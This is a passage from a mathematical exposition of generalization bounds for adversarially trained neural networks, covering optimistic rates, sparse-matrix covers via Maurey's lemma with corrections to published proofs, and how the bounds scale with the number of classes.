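The bounds so far fall like 1/√n. For ordinary losses, learning theory also has "optimistic" bounds, which fall almost like 1/n if the training loss is zero. Mustafa and colleagues extend them to adversarial losses, under a condition on how the loss flattens out near zero. For any two networks, with adversarial losses h̃₁ and h̃₂ on the same example, they require

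|h̃₁ − h̃₂| ≤ κ · √max{h̃₁, h̃₂} · D,

where D is the largest difference between the two networks' scores over all classes and perturbations. Where both losses are small, a change in the scores must have little effect on them. The piecewise linear margin loss fails this condition, because it falls at a constant slope until it reaches 0. A smooth version meets it: for a margin t between 0 and γ, the loss is 2(t/γ)³ − 3(t/γ)² + 1, which is flat at both ends.

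The paper gives κ = 4√6/γ for this loss in the main text and 2√6/γ in the appendix. Only the main-text value is valid, because the smallest constant for which the inequality holds is 4√3/γ, about 6.9/γ, and 2√6/γ is about 4.9/γ. For example, when γ = 1, the losses at the scores (0.9, 0) and (0.895, 0.005) differ by 0.0056, but the inequality with the appendix's constant would limit the difference to 0.0045.

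The proof has three parts.

1. *Look only at networks with adversarial training loss at most r.* If a cover approximates the scores on the extended sample to within η, the condition bounds the root mean square error in the adversarial losses by κη√(2r). The smaller r is, the coarser the cover of the scores can be.
2. *Apply Dudley's integral to this smaller class.* Suppose the scores have a cover with ln N∞(η) ≤ R/η² for all relevant η. The Rademacher complexity is then at most √(r·r\*), where r\* is of order κ²R(ln n)²/n.
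3. *Use a theorem of Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari.* It converts a complexity bound proportional to √r into a bound on the risk.

For a loss between 0 and 1, write E = (ln(1/δ) + ln ln n)/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

Risk(f) ≤ Risk_n(f) + 106r\* + 48E + √( Risk_n(f) · (8r\* + 4E) ).

If the adversarial training loss is zero, the square-root term is zero and the bound falls like 1/n, up to logarithms. If the loss is small but positive, the square-root term dominates for large n and the bound falls like 1/√n, with a small constant. Adversarial training can come close to zero loss, since the VGG-19 network reached near-zero training error. However, the smooth margin loss is at least the error rate, and can be well above it if many images have margins smaller than γ.

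Mustafa and colleagues describe these as the first fast rates for adversarial deep learning. Earlier fast rates under adversarial attack applied to linear classifiers on Gaussian data, or to linear and kernel classifiers on separable data.

The faster rate improves only bounds that are already small. With r = 1, the second part of the proof covers the whole class and bounds its complexity by √r\*, so the usual theorem bounds the gap by 2√r\* plus the confidence term. Ignoring the confidence terms, the optimistic bound for a training loss of zero is smaller only if 106r\* < 2√r\*, or √r\* < 1/53. The usual bound on the gap is then already below 0.04. When √r\* is above 1, as in all the deep examples so far, squaring it makes the bound larger.

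### Does the logarithm hide a factor of √(Ld)?

Xiao and colleagues object that Q is at least of order √(Ld), although it looks logarithmic. They keep only the power (6ελn)ᵈ, whose logarithm is d ln(6ελn), and observe that λ contains a product of spectral norms. If these norms all equal s, the product contributes about dL ln s to this logarithm, whose square root is then of order √(Ld).

The factor √(d ln(6ελn)) always contains √d, but it grows like √L only if the spectral norms are, on average, above 1 by a fixed factor, because only then does the logarithm of s₂⋯s_L grow in proportion to depth. If a 19-layer network for CIFAR-10 has spectral norms all equal to 1 and 6ελn equal to a million, the factor is 206. If the norms are all 2 instead, the eighteen layers after the first add 12.5 to the logarithm and the factor rises to 284. If they are all 1/2, it falls to 64. Even when the norms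 are 2, the increase is minor next to the product s₁⋯s_L, which multiplies the bound directly and equals 2¹⁹, or about 524,000.

A better choice of V would not remove the √d. Comparing volumes shows that covering an ℓp ball of radius ε in d dimensions to within ζ/(2λ) takes at least (2λε/ζ)ᵈ perturbations, so ln|V| is proportional to d whenever ε > ζ/(2λ). Mustafa and colleagues suggest instead exploiting how the networks use their inputs. For example, if a model first reduces its input to d′ dimensions, they expect a bound that depends on d′ instead of d, but they leave the proof to future work.

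## Covering with sparse weight matrices

Covering the weights makes the bound depend on the number of weights, and covering the perturbations makes it depend on the input dimension. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues avoid both by approximating each weight matrix with one that has few nonzero entries. For fixed weight-matrix norms, their bound depends on the widths and the input dimension only through logarithms.

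Let s_j bound the spectral norm of W_j and a_j its entrywise ℓ1 norm. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is Λ-Lipschitz in the network's output, and that no perturbed input is longer than B̃. In the conference version, Xiao and colleagues state that with probability at least 1 − δ the robust generalization gap of every network in the class is at most of order

(ΛB̃/√n) · s₁s₂⋯s_L · (Σ (a_j/s_j)^(2/3))^(3/2) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

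up to logarithmic factors. The attack affects this expression only through B̃, which for the typical CIFAR-10 image considered earlier is about 6% larger than B. They conclude that "the complexity of standard and robust generalization is nearly identical". But this compares two upper bounds, and the complexities themselves could differ much more, or be far smaller than either bound.

The conference version is a two-page abstract, and the proof is in the full paper. The proof has a gap and its covering theorem is misprinted, but the final bound still holds. The objections and corrections below come from an independent check, not from the paper.

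### Maurey's lemma

The main tool is a lemma that Gilles Pisier published in 1980 and credited to B. Maurey. Any point in a convex hull, that is, any weighted average of a given set of vertices, can be approximated by a plain average of k vertices, with repetitions allowed. The error falls like 1/√k, whatever the dimension of the space.

To apply it to a weight matrix, take as vertices the matrices with a single nonzero entry, equal to a or −a. A layer with m_j units and m_(j−1) inputs has 2m_jm_(j−1) of these. Every matrix W with entrywise ℓ1 norm at most a is a weighted average of them. The vertex that matches the position and sign of an entry w gets weight |w|/a, and any weight left over goes in equal parts to some vertex and its negative, which cancel. The lemma then gives, for every k, an average Ŵ of k vertices with

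‖W − Ŵ‖_F ≤ a/√k.

To prove this, Bartlett and colleagues pick the k vertices independently at random, choosing each vertex with probability equal to its weight, so the expected value of a pick is W. Every vertex has Frobenius norm a, so the expected squared distance of one pick from W is a² − ‖W‖_F², which is at most a². Averaging k picks divides this expectation by k. Some set of k picks must have an average at least this close to W, and that average is Ŵ.

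For example, let W have rows (0.5, 0.3) and (−0.2, 0), so that its ℓ1 norm is 1, and let k = 4. Each pick contributes an entry of 0.25 or −0.25. Choosing the top-left entry twice and the other two nonzero entries once each gives a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.25) and (−0.25, 0). Its distance from W is 0.07. The lemma guarantees a distance of at most 0.5, and random picks have a root mean square error of 0.39. The eight vertices give at most 8⁴ = 4,096 averages of four, which cover all 2 × 2 matrices with ℓ1 norm at most 1 to within 0.5.

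The saving is much greater for large layers. Covering all 512 × 512 matrices with ℓ1 norm at most 10 to within a Frobenius distance of 1 takes k = 100 picks from 524,288 vertices, so the logarithm of the number of matrices in the cover is at most 100 ln(524,288), or about 1,300. The volume estimate for the Frobenius ball of radius 10 is 892,000. The advantage disappears at small covering radii, because k grows like the inverse square of the covering radius while the volume estimate grows only logarithmically. In this example, the volume estimate is smaller for covering radii below about 0.027.

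### One matrix for all inputs

A uniform cover of a layer is a finite set of matrices with the following property. For every W in the class there is one Ŵ in the set such that

‖Wz − Ŵz‖ ≤ ζ for every input z of length at most r.

The order matters here, since Ŵ has to be chosen before z. Maurey's lemma provides such a set. The left-hand side is at most ‖W − Ŵ‖_F ‖z‖, so it is enough to have ‖W − Ŵ‖_F ≤ ζ/r, and k = ⌈a²r²/ζ²⌉ picks achieve this. For layer j, the number N_j of matrices therefore satisfies

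ln N_j ≤ ⌈a_j²r²/ζ²⌉ ln(2m_jm_(j−1)).

Xiao and colleagues give the same estimate, but their printed definition lets Ŵ depend on z. Their proof applies Maurey's lemma to the product Wz, so different inputs may need different sparse matrices. This makes the rest of the argument circular, because the comparison lemma supplies an input x̄ that is worst either for the original network or for its approximation. So x̄ may depend on Ŵ, which under the printed definition already depends on x̄.

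A small example shows that the weaker property is not enough. Let a single linear unit have weights (½, ½), and let the attacker choose whichever of the inputs (1, −3) and (−3, 1) gives the higher score. The unit scores −1 at both. With a = 1 and k = 1, the available sparse vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives. The vector (−1, 0) gives the correct score at the first input, and (0, −1) gives it at the second. But the attacker's highest score is 1 against (1, 0) or (0, 1) and 3 against either of their negatives, so all four sparse vectors misstate the highest score by at least 2.

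Applying the lemma to W itself, as above, repairs the proof without changing the number of picks or the set of sparse matrices. The number of picks is the same as in the printed argument because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is a or −a maps z to a vector of length at most a‖z‖. The only change is that a single sparse matrix now works for all inputs.

### Keeping the spectral norms bounded

A sparse matrix can stretch its input more than the matrix it approximates. The 2 × 2 matrix with all entries ½ has spectral norm 1 and ℓ1 norm 2. With k = 1, its approximation has a single nonzero entry, equal to 2, so its spectral norm is 2. In a deep network, these increases would multiply from layer to layer.

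One general remedy is to discard every sparse matrix that approximates no member of the class and replace each remaining one with a member it approximates. By the triangle inequality, this at most doubles the radius of the cover. The 2017 proof by Bartlett and colleagues also needs such a step, because its recursion assumes that the cover elements belong to the class, but the matrices constructed in its covering lemma may not.

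Lowering every singular value of Ŵ that exceeds s_j to s_j avoids even the doubling. The result is the closest matrix to Ŵ, in Frobenius distance, with spectral norm at most s_j. The matrices that satisfy this bound form a convex set, and moving a point to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from any member of the set. In the example, the entry 2 becomes 1, and the distance to the original matrix falls from 1.73 to 1. The new matrices may have many nonzero entries, but the proof uses only the number of matrices, which has not grown.

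### From single layers to the whole network

Given a network f, let Ŵ_j be a cover matrix within Frobenius distance δ_j of W_j for each layer j, and let f̂ be the network built from these cover matrices. Once these matrices are fixed, the comparison lemma applied to f and f̂ gives an input x̄ for each training example. This input can depend on the matrices of both networks because they are all fixed before the lemma is applied.

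The layer-by-layer swapping argument used for the weight cover also works here, with spectral norms in place of Frobenius norms. It shows that the adversarial losses of f and f̂ differ by at most ΛR Σ δ_j/s_j on every training example, where R = B̃s₁s₂⋯s_L.

To keep this below ζ, give layer j a share q_j of the total error, with the shares adding up to 1. This means δ_j = q_j s_j ζ/(ΛR). Apart from rounding, the number of picks needed in all layers together is

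Σ a_j²/δ_j² = (Λ²R²/ζ²) Σ (a_j/s_j)²/q_j².

The best shares make (a_j/s_j)²/q_j³ the same in every layer, since otherwise moving a little of the error from one layer to another would reduce the sum. Hence q_j is proportional to (a_j/s_j)^(2/3), and the last sum becomes S³, where

S = Σ (a_j/s_j)^(2/3).

For example, if two layers have ratios a_j/s_j of 8 and 1, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the sum is 125, whereas equal shares would give 260. If all L layers have the same ratio, equal shares are best, and S³ is L³ times the square of that ratio.

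Let m̄ be the largest layer width, counting the input. Multiplying the numbers of matrices in all layers gives

ln N(ζ) ≤ (Λ²B̃²/ζ²) · s₁²s₂²⋯s_L² · S³ · ln(2m̄²).

Rounding the number of picks up to a whole number at most doubles the right-hand side. (If a_j ≤ δ_j, the zero matrix alone covers the layer, so no picks are needed.) For non-ReLU activations that map 0 to 0, the square of each Lipschitz constant appears as a further factor.

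### The misprinted covering theorem

Xiao and colleagues state their covering theorem for the distance that adds up squared differences over the sample without dividing by n. A radius of ζ in that distance is a radius of ζ/√n in the root mean square, so the correct statement is

ln N(ζ) ≤ (Λ²B̃²n/ζ²) · s₁²s₂²⋯s_L² · S³ · ln(2m̄²).

The printed theorem omits the squares on the norm factors and the factor of n. Two changes of scale show that both are necessary. If we double the last weight matrix of every network, all outputs double, so for a loss that is linear in the output, a cover at radius 2ζ should need exactly as many elements as a cover at radius ζ did before. The factor s_L² quadruples and cancels the 4 from the radius, whereas an unsquared s_L would halve the estimate. If we instead include every training example four times, all distances double, and the number of elements at radius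 2ζ should again equal the old number at ζ. The estimate has this property only if n is in the numerator.

The missing n comes from the matrix that has all n perturbed inputs as its columns. Its Frobenius norm can be as large as B̃√n, but the printed proof uses B̃. The proof also sets the error allowed in each layer using the spectral norms of the layers before it, but should use those of the layers after it, which amplify the error.

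None of this changes the theorem on the generalization gap. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, Dudley's integral can stop at 1. With the cut-off α = 1/√n and the corrected covering number, it gives

Rad(H̃) ≤ (1/√n) · (8 + 6ΛB̃ · s₁s₂⋯s_L · S^(3/2) · √ln(2m̄²) · ln n),

where rounding can raise the 6 to about 8.5. This has the rate and the norm factors of the published theorem. Without the factor n in the covering number, the same calculation would give a main term that falls like ln n/n, which is faster than the theorem claims.

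The bound can still be large even though its formula no longer contains the number of weights. For the earlier network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 60,000 training examples, with Λ = 1, B̃ = 1.1 and all spectral norms equal to 1, the weight cover gave a bound of 28.7. If every weight matrix has ℓ1 norm 1, which at spectral norm 1 allows only one nonzero entry, the new bound is 5.8, still more than ten times the trivial 0.5. If each matrix has entries of equal size and Frobenius norm 1, its ℓ1 norm is the square root of its number of entries, or 280, 100 and 10 for the three layers. The bound then depends on the width through these norms and is about 636.

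### Comparison with the bound for the ordinary loss

For the ordinary loss, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues gives, up to logarithms,

(ΛB/√n) · s₁s₂⋯s_L · (Σ (b_j/s_j)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where b_j bounds the (2,1) norm of W_j, the sum of the Euclidean lengths of its rows. The adversarial bound has the same form, with B̃ in place of B and the ℓ1 norm in place of the (2,1) norm. Xiao and colleagues say that they match the best-known bound for the ordinary loss. Strictly, they match the first preprint of the 2017 paper, which used the ℓ1 norm. The later version replaced it by the (2,1) norm, which is never larger and can be smaller by a factor of √m_(j−1). For layers with 512 inputs that is a factor of up to 22.6, and it remains even when the attack radius is zero.

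Bartlett and colleagues report that the choice between these norms made a negligible difference in their experiments, which compared the distributions of classification margins, divided by the complexity measure, for different datasets and labels. Changing the norm could multiply every margin by a similar factor without affecting this comparison, so the result doesn't show that the two bounds are about equally small.

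The bound in terms of the (2,1) norm requires knowing the inputs. Suppose the inputs to a layer are fixed, and let c_l be the root mean square of their l-th coordinate over the sample. The effect of an error in a weight that multiplies coordinate l is proportional to c_l, so the 2017 cover rescales its vertices to use smaller steps for weights on larger coordinates. The a in Maurey's lemma is then the sum of |w|c_l over all entries w of the matrix, where l is the column of w. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to each row, this sum is at most b_j times the root mean square length of the inputs. If the inputs can be any vectors of length at most r, any one coordinate may be as large as r, so r replaces every c_l and the sum becomes a_jr.

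For the (2,1) norm, no choice of vertices gives a uniform cover of similar size. The (2,1) norm of a layer with a single unit and m inputs is the Euclidean length of its weight vector. Two weight vectors give similar outputs on all inputs of length at most 1 only if the vectors are close. A uniform cover is therefore a cover of a Euclidean ball, and comparing volumes shows that it has at least (b_j/ζ)ᵐ elements, a bound whose logarithm is proportional to the width.

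Mustafa and colleagues fixed the inputs in advance as an extended sample, which let them keep the (2,1) norm but added a factor of about √d to their bound. Neither bound is always smaller. If each matrix has one nonzero entry, the two norms are equal and the sparse cover gives the smaller bound. If the weights are evenly spread and the hidden layers are much wider than the input, the ℓ1 norm can exceed the (2,1) norm by more than a factor of √d.

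In their 2017 bound, Bartlett and colleagues measure b_j as the distance from a reference matrix chosen before seeing the data, such as the identity for a layer that changes its input only slightly. A uniform cover can also use a reference matrix, with distance measured in the ℓ1 norm, because adding a fixed matrix to every element of a cover changes neither its size nor its accuracy. If the reference is the m × m identity, a layer equal to it contributes 0 to S instead of m^(2/3), although s_j must still bound the spectral norm of the whole weight matrix.

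### Using the clean inputs as well

A uniform cover is accurate on every vector of a given length. This is stronger than necessary, because the perturbed inputs all lie close to the n known clean inputs. Combining the two covers takes advantage of this closeness, although Xiao and colleagues do not combine them.

Suppose that the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most η. Build the cover layer by layer, as in the 2017 proof. When the time comes to choose Ŵ_j, the earlier cover matrices are fixed, so the vectors ẑᵢ that they produce from the clean inputs are known. The attack can move each of these vectors by at most ρ = ηs₁⋯s_(j−1). Measure the distance between W_j and Ŵ_j by the square root of

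(1/n) Σ ‖(W_j − Ŵ_j)ẑᵢ‖² + ρ²‖W_j − Ŵ_j‖_F².

The first term controls the error at the clean inputs, and the second controls how much an attack can add to it. If this distance is at most δ, the layer's root mean square error is at most √2 δ for all perturbations, including those chosen after Ŵ_j is fixed.

Maurey's lemma works in this distance too. A matrix with a single entry 1 in column l has size √(c_l² + ρ²), which is at most c_l + ρ, where c_l now refers to the vectors ẑᵢ. After rescaling the vertices by their sizes, the quantity that replaces a is at most

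s₁⋯s_(j−1) · (b_jB + a_jη).

Up to a constant factor, the final bound therefore has b_jB + a_jη in place of a_jB̃. The ℓ1 norm multiplies only the length of the perturbation, and as η goes to 0 the bound reduces to the 2017 bound, which uses the (2,1) norm.

For the typical CIFAR-10 image, B is 27.7 and an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 gives η = 1.74. If the weights in each row of the first layer have equal size, then a₁ is √3072 ≈ 55.4 times b₁. The uniform cover gives a₁B̃ ≈ 1,630 b₁ for this layer, and the combined cover gives about 124 b₁, of which 96 b₁ is due to the attack. Even with the combined cover, a perturbation that lengthens the image by at most about 6% can more than quadruple the first layer's term.

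## Bounds for more than two classes

With K classes, a network outputs K scores and the loss depends on all of them. The bound can grow in proportion to K or hardly at all, depending on the method and on which norms stay fixed.

### The margin and the ramp loss

For a vector z of K scores and a correct label y, the margin defined earlier is

margin(z, y) = z_y − max { z_k : k ≠ y }.

The prediction is correct when the margin is positive. The ramp loss is the piecewise linear margin loss used in the perturbation-cover bounds. It equals 1 − margin/γ, clipped to the interval [0, 1].

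The ramp loss never increases as the margin grows, so the attacker looks for the perturbed input with the smallest margin. The attacker may aim for any of the K − 1 wrong classes, so this worst-case margin is the minimum of f_y(x′) − f_k(x′) over all allowed inputs x′ and all k ≠ y. The adversarial loss is the ramp loss at the worst-case margin.

An example counts as a robust error if its worst-case margin is 0 or less, and as a robust margin error if its worst-case margin is below γ. The adversarial ramp loss lies between these two:

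| Worst-case margin | Robust error | Adversarial ramp loss | Robust margin error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 0 and γ | 0 | between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| γ or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Combined with the Rademacher theorem, this gives a statement about classification errors instead of losses. For a γ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

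robust error rate on new data ≤ robust margin error rate on the training data + 2 Rad(H̃) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* takes this corollary from Yin and colleagues. A smaller γ lowers the training term because fewer examples fall short of the required margin, but it also makes the ramp steeper, which raises the bound on Rad(H̃).

### How steep the ramp is, in two norms

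Let u and z be two score vectors for the same label y. Two maxima differ by at most the largest difference between their entries, so

|margin(u, y) − margin(z, y)| ≤ |u_y − z_y| + max { |u_k − z_k| : k ≠ y }.

Neither term on the right exceeds ‖u − z‖∞, so the margin changes by at most 2‖u − z‖∞. The ramp has slope 1/γ, so the ramp loss is 2/γ-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. Mustafa and colleagues use this form.

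*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* also proves a constant of 2/γ, but for the ℓ2 norm. This is weaker because the largest coordinate of a vector never exceeds its Euclidean length. A smaller constant of √2/γ suffices for the ℓ2 norm, since the right-hand side above is a sum of two coordinate differences and |p| + |q| ≤ √2·√(p² + q²).

Neither constant can be made smaller. With two classes, the first of which is correct, the score vectors (γ, 0) and (γ/2, γ/2) have losses 0 and 1. They are γ/2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm and γ/√2 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so the difference in loss divided by the distance is exactly 2/γ and √2/γ, respectively.

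The number of classes appears in neither constant. It enters when one passes from the loss to the complexity of the K scores.

### Vector contraction without an attack

For a network with one output, the contraction inequality removes a Λ-Lipschitz loss from the bound and introduces a factor of Λ. A vector contraction inequality does the same for K outputs. Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2017), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification*, trace the first such result to Koltchinskii and Panchenko, who bounded the complexity of a maximum of K functions by the sum of the K separate complexities.

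That sum ignores any constraint that applies to the classes jointly. Suppose there are two classes with one weight each, and w₁² + w₂² ≤ 1. Bounding the classes separately allows both weights to equal 1, so the bound covers the whole square around the unit disc. With K classes, the square becomes a K-dimensional cube, whose corners are √K times as far from the origin as the constraint allows.

Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, keeps the constraint. If the loss is Λ-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, then

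E sup Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ √2 Λ · E sup Σᵢ Σ_k σᵢₖ f_k(xᵢ),

where both suprema run over the class and the right-hand side has a separate random sign σᵢₖ for every example and every output. The proof replaces the examples one at a time. At each step the Lipschitz property produces the length of a difference of two score vectors, and Khintchine's inequality bounds that length by √2 times the average size of a randomly signed sum of its coordinates.

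Maurer shows that the left-hand side cannot be bounded by a universal constant times Λ E sup ‖Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)‖, which uses only one sign per example.

The K signs per example have a price. For a linear classifier f(x) = Wx with Frobenius norm at most M, the double sum is at most M times the length of a random vector with K blocks, and Maurer bounds it by M√(K Σ‖xᵢ‖²). After division by n, and with Λ = √2/γ for the ramp loss, this gives

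Rad ≤ (2MB/γ) √(K/n).

The factor of √K comes from the K signs on the right-hand side of the inequality. Lei and colleagues attribute it to turning an ℓ∞-Lipschitz property into an ℓ2 one, but that conversion doesn't increase the Lipschitz constant.

Two other results use the ℓ∞ property directly. Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, cover each output separately, to within the same largest difference on the sample. Combining K covers multiplies their sizes, so the logarithm grows by a factor of K and Dudley's integral by √K. Translating the covering numbers back into Rademacher complexities gives

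Rad(loss class) ≤ C Λ √K · r · (ln(β/r))^(3/2 + δ),

where β bounds the scores and the losses, δ is any positive number, C depends on δ, and r is the largest complexity of a single output. This r refers to the worst possible sample of n inputs, not the actual one.

When complexities are measured on the actual sample, a factor of order K is unavoidable. Let the sample contain n/K copies of each of K coordinate vectors, and let output k be either x_k or −x_k. Each output is nonzero on only n/K examples, so its complexity on the sample is at most 1/√(nK). The maximum of the outputs can be set to 0 or 1 separately for each group of identical examples, so its complexity is at least √(K/(8n)), which is at least K/√8 times the complexity of any single output.

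Lei and colleagues avoid covering the outputs one by one. For linear classifiers, they string the K rows of W together into one long vector, whose length is the Frobenius norm of W. Each input x becomes K long inputs, with x in block k and zeros elsewhere, so that every score is an inner product with the same weight vector. This turns the problem into a single linear class on nK points. The greedy argument given earlier for one output then bounds the cover of the losses by

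ln N(ζ) ≤ (4M²B²/(γ²ζ²)) ln(2nK + 1).

For the multi-class support vector machine of Crammer and Singer, a linear method with this kind of norm constraint, Lei and colleagues give a bound that depends logarithmically on the number of classes K, where the earlier dependence was √K.

How each method scales with K also depends on which norm is held fixed. The table compares fixing the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix with fixing the length of each row. When the row lengths are fixed, the Frobenius norm grows like √K.

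| Method for linear classifiers | Frobenius norm fixed | Row lengths fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of K complexities | K | K |
| Maurer | √K | K |
| Foster and Rakhlin | √K, times logarithms | √K, times logarithms |
| Lei and colleagues | logarithmic | √K, times logarithms |

The bound from the cover on nK points depends on K only through a logarithm, but it can still be larger than the bound from Maurer's inequality. With MB/γ = 1, n = 50,000 and K = 1,000, Maurer's inequality gives 0.28, while the cover gives 0.47 with a single radius and 2.5 with Dudley's integral cut off at 1/√n.

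### Why an attack gets in the way

All these inequalities compare networks at inputs x₁, …, xₙ that stay the same for every network. Under attack, network f suffers its loss at xᵢ*(f), its own worst version of xᵢ. One can still apply Maurer's inequality formally, by treating f(xᵢ*(f)) as the vector of outputs. What remains is then

E sup Σᵢ Σ_k σᵢₖ f_k(xᵢ*(f)),

and the inputs in this sum still depend on every weight in the network. The loss is gone but the attack is not, which is the obstacle that stopped layer peeling. (Linear classifiers escape it, because the lowest value of f_y(x′) − f_k(x′) has a formula.)

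With a finite list V of perturbations, the inputs are fixed, but each example has K|V| scores. The largest ramp loss over the list is still √2/γ-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm of all these scores, so Maurer's inequality applies. But for a linear classifier, the factor √K becomes √(K|V|). The list used earlier for CIFAR-10 had 10^18,432 elements, so √|V| is 10^9,216. The inequality of Foster and Rakhlin has the same problem because it also includes a factor of the square root of the number of outputs.

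With more than two classes, a weight cover works because it needs no contraction inequality. A perturbation cover also works because it can use an ℓ∞ argument whose bound depends on the number of scores only through its logarithm.

### Using the Lipschitz property inside the weight cover

Let f̂ be the network built from the grid matrices nearest to those of f. The comparison lemma supplies one input x̄ per training example, and at that input the two adversarial losses differ by at most

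(2/γ) ‖f(x̄) − f̂(x̄)‖₂.

The layer-by-layer swap bounds this distance as before, since nothing in it requires a single output. The rest of the two-class proof goes through with Λ = 2/γ. With P = Σ m_j m_(j−1) weights and m_L = K, the multi-class theorem of *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* is

Rad(H̃) ≤ (48/(γ√n)) · B̃ · √(P ln(3L)) · M₁M₂⋯M_L.

The sharper ℓ2 constant √2/γ would lower 48 to about 34.

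The bound has no separate factor of K because the proof never splits the loss into K one-output problems. The bound still depends on K, as the paper notes. The last layer's m_(L−1)K weights count towards P, and the norm M_L may also grow with K. If every class has a weight vector of length β, then M_L = β√K.

The spectral version of the theorem can reduce the second effect. A matrix with ten orthogonal rows of length β has spectral norm β, whereas one with ten identical rows of that length has spectral norm β√10. So how much extra classes increase the bound depends on how similar their weight vectors are. Once K exceeds m_(L−1), the rows cannot all be orthogonal, and the spectral norm is at least β√(K/m_(L−1)).

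The published calculation makes no use of the fact that the ramp loss is at most 1, and this fact changes the bound a great deal. Subtracting ½ from every loss leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged and puts every function within ½ of zero. Dudley's integral can therefore stop at ½. With Λ = 2/γ and R = B̃M₁M₂⋯M_L, the same cover gives

Rad(H̃) ≤ 6 √( P (ln(6LΛR) + 1)/n ),

provided that 2LΛR ≥ 1. The product of norms now appears only inside a logarithm. In exchange, the bound is close to a pure count of weights, and it says nothing unless n is far larger than P.

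The same substitution for Λ works in the sparse-cover bound. That bound depends on K through the entrywise ℓ1 norm of the last matrix, which is proportional to K if every row has the same ℓ1 norm.

### Treating classes and perturbations together

For each training example, the network produces K|V| scores, one for each class at each perturbation in the finite list V. Changing each score by at most η changes each ramp loss by at most 2η/γ, so the largest of these losses also changes by at most 2η/γ, regardless of the number of scores. The adversarial loss over the list is therefore a 2/γ-Lipschitz function, in the ℓ∞ norm, of the network's outputs on the extended sample.

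For a linear classifier, the long-vector construction then needs nK|V| points. Half of the radius ζ pays for replacing the ball by the list, so the scores must be accurate to within γζ/4. The greedy argument gives

ln N(ζ) ≤ (16M²B̃²/(γ²ζ²)) ln(2nK|V| + 1).

The classes and the perturbations contribute ln K and ln|V|, which add up. Mustafa and colleagues reach the same structure through Zhang's theorem.

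The paper describes its bounds as growing like log K, but its formulas are slightly better than that. In the linear bound, K appears only inside √ln(nK(12εωn/γ)ᵈ), leaving out constants and another factor that does not involve K. Under the square root, ln K is added to a term proportional to d. For the CIFAR-10 list, going from 10 classes to 1,000 raises √ln(2nK|V|) from 206.05 to 206.06. When the attacker has only twenty fixed alterations, the same change raises it from 4.1 to 4.6.

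Mustafa and colleagues contrast this with a dependence of order K in Khim and Loh's bound, and of order K√K in the bounds from Yin and colleagues and from a 2021 manuscript of *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*. The published version of that paper no longer has such a factor. The citation shows that some version of the weight-cover paper was circulating before Mustafa and colleagues' work appeared in July 2022.

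Such a comparison assumes a fixed Frobenius norm M. If the row lengths are fixed instead, both M and the linear bound grow like √K.

For deep networks, the number of classes enters the bound less directly. The units of a hidden layer share the permitted error ζ, so the layer's log covering number is proportional to (Σ βᵢ)²/ζ², where βᵢ is the length of unit i's weight vector. In the last layer, each score may be wrong by the full ζ because the loss responds only to the largest error. The log covering number is then proportional to Σ βᵢ²/ζ², where Σ βᵢ² is the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's weight matrix. If the K rows of this matrix have equal length, the norm in the bound is smaller by a factor of √K than it would be if the last layer were treated like a hidden one.

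The K-dependent part of the deep bound is therefore

s_L √( H + b_L²/s_L² ), with H = Σ b_j²/s_j² over the hidden layers,

where s_L is the length of the longest row of the last matrix and b_L its Frobenius norm. If all rows have the same length, b_L²/s_L² is exactly K. With fixed row lengths, the bound grows like √K only once K is comparable to H. The number of classes also appears in the largest width m̄ and in Γ, but both of these sit inside the logarithm.

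### Ten classes and a thousand

Consider a network with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and K outputs, trained on 50,000 images under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255. Let γ = 1 and B̃ = 29.5, the value for the typical CIFAR-10 image. Suppose the rows of each hidden matrix are orthogonal and have length 1, so each matrix has spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm 22.6 and (2,1) norm 512. Suppose also that the entries of the first matrix all have the same absolute value, so its (1,∞) norm is 55.4.

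Suppose the last matrix of a ten-class network has ten rows of length 1, so its Frobenius norm is √10. Two natural ways to extend this to a thousand classes are to keep the Frobenius norm at √10, which shrinks every row to length 0.1, or to keep the rows at length 1, which raises the Frobenius norm to √1,000.

The table gives the main term in the bound on the robust generalization gap. For the weight cover, this term is 2 Rad(H̃). The last row omits the unspecified constant C in the bound of Mustafa and colleagues.

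| Method | K = 10 | K = 1,000, same Frobenius norm | K = 1,000, same row length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cover, published theorem | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁸ |
| Weight cover, integral stopped at ½ | 285 | 322 | 346 |
| Perturbation cover, divided by C | 7.1 × 10⁵ | 6.6 × 10⁴ | 7.1 × 10⁵ |

Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 1, and none of these numbers limits it any further. They do show how the bound depends on K.

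In the published weight-cover theorem, the extra classes raise the number of weights from 1.84 to 2.35 million, which increases the bound by 13%. If row lengths are held fixed, M_L increases the bound by another factor of 10. Stopping the integral at ½ almost removes that factor, because the norms are then inside the logarithm. It also lowers the bound for ten classes by a factor of about 145,000.

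For the perturbation cover with fixed row lengths, increasing the number of classes K from 10 to 1,000 raises the bound by only 0.1%. The increase is small mainly because K is added to the much larger contribution of the hidden layers, H = 2 × 512² = 524,288, and has little to do with the logarithm of K. A linear classifier has no hidden layers, so its bound would rise tenfold.

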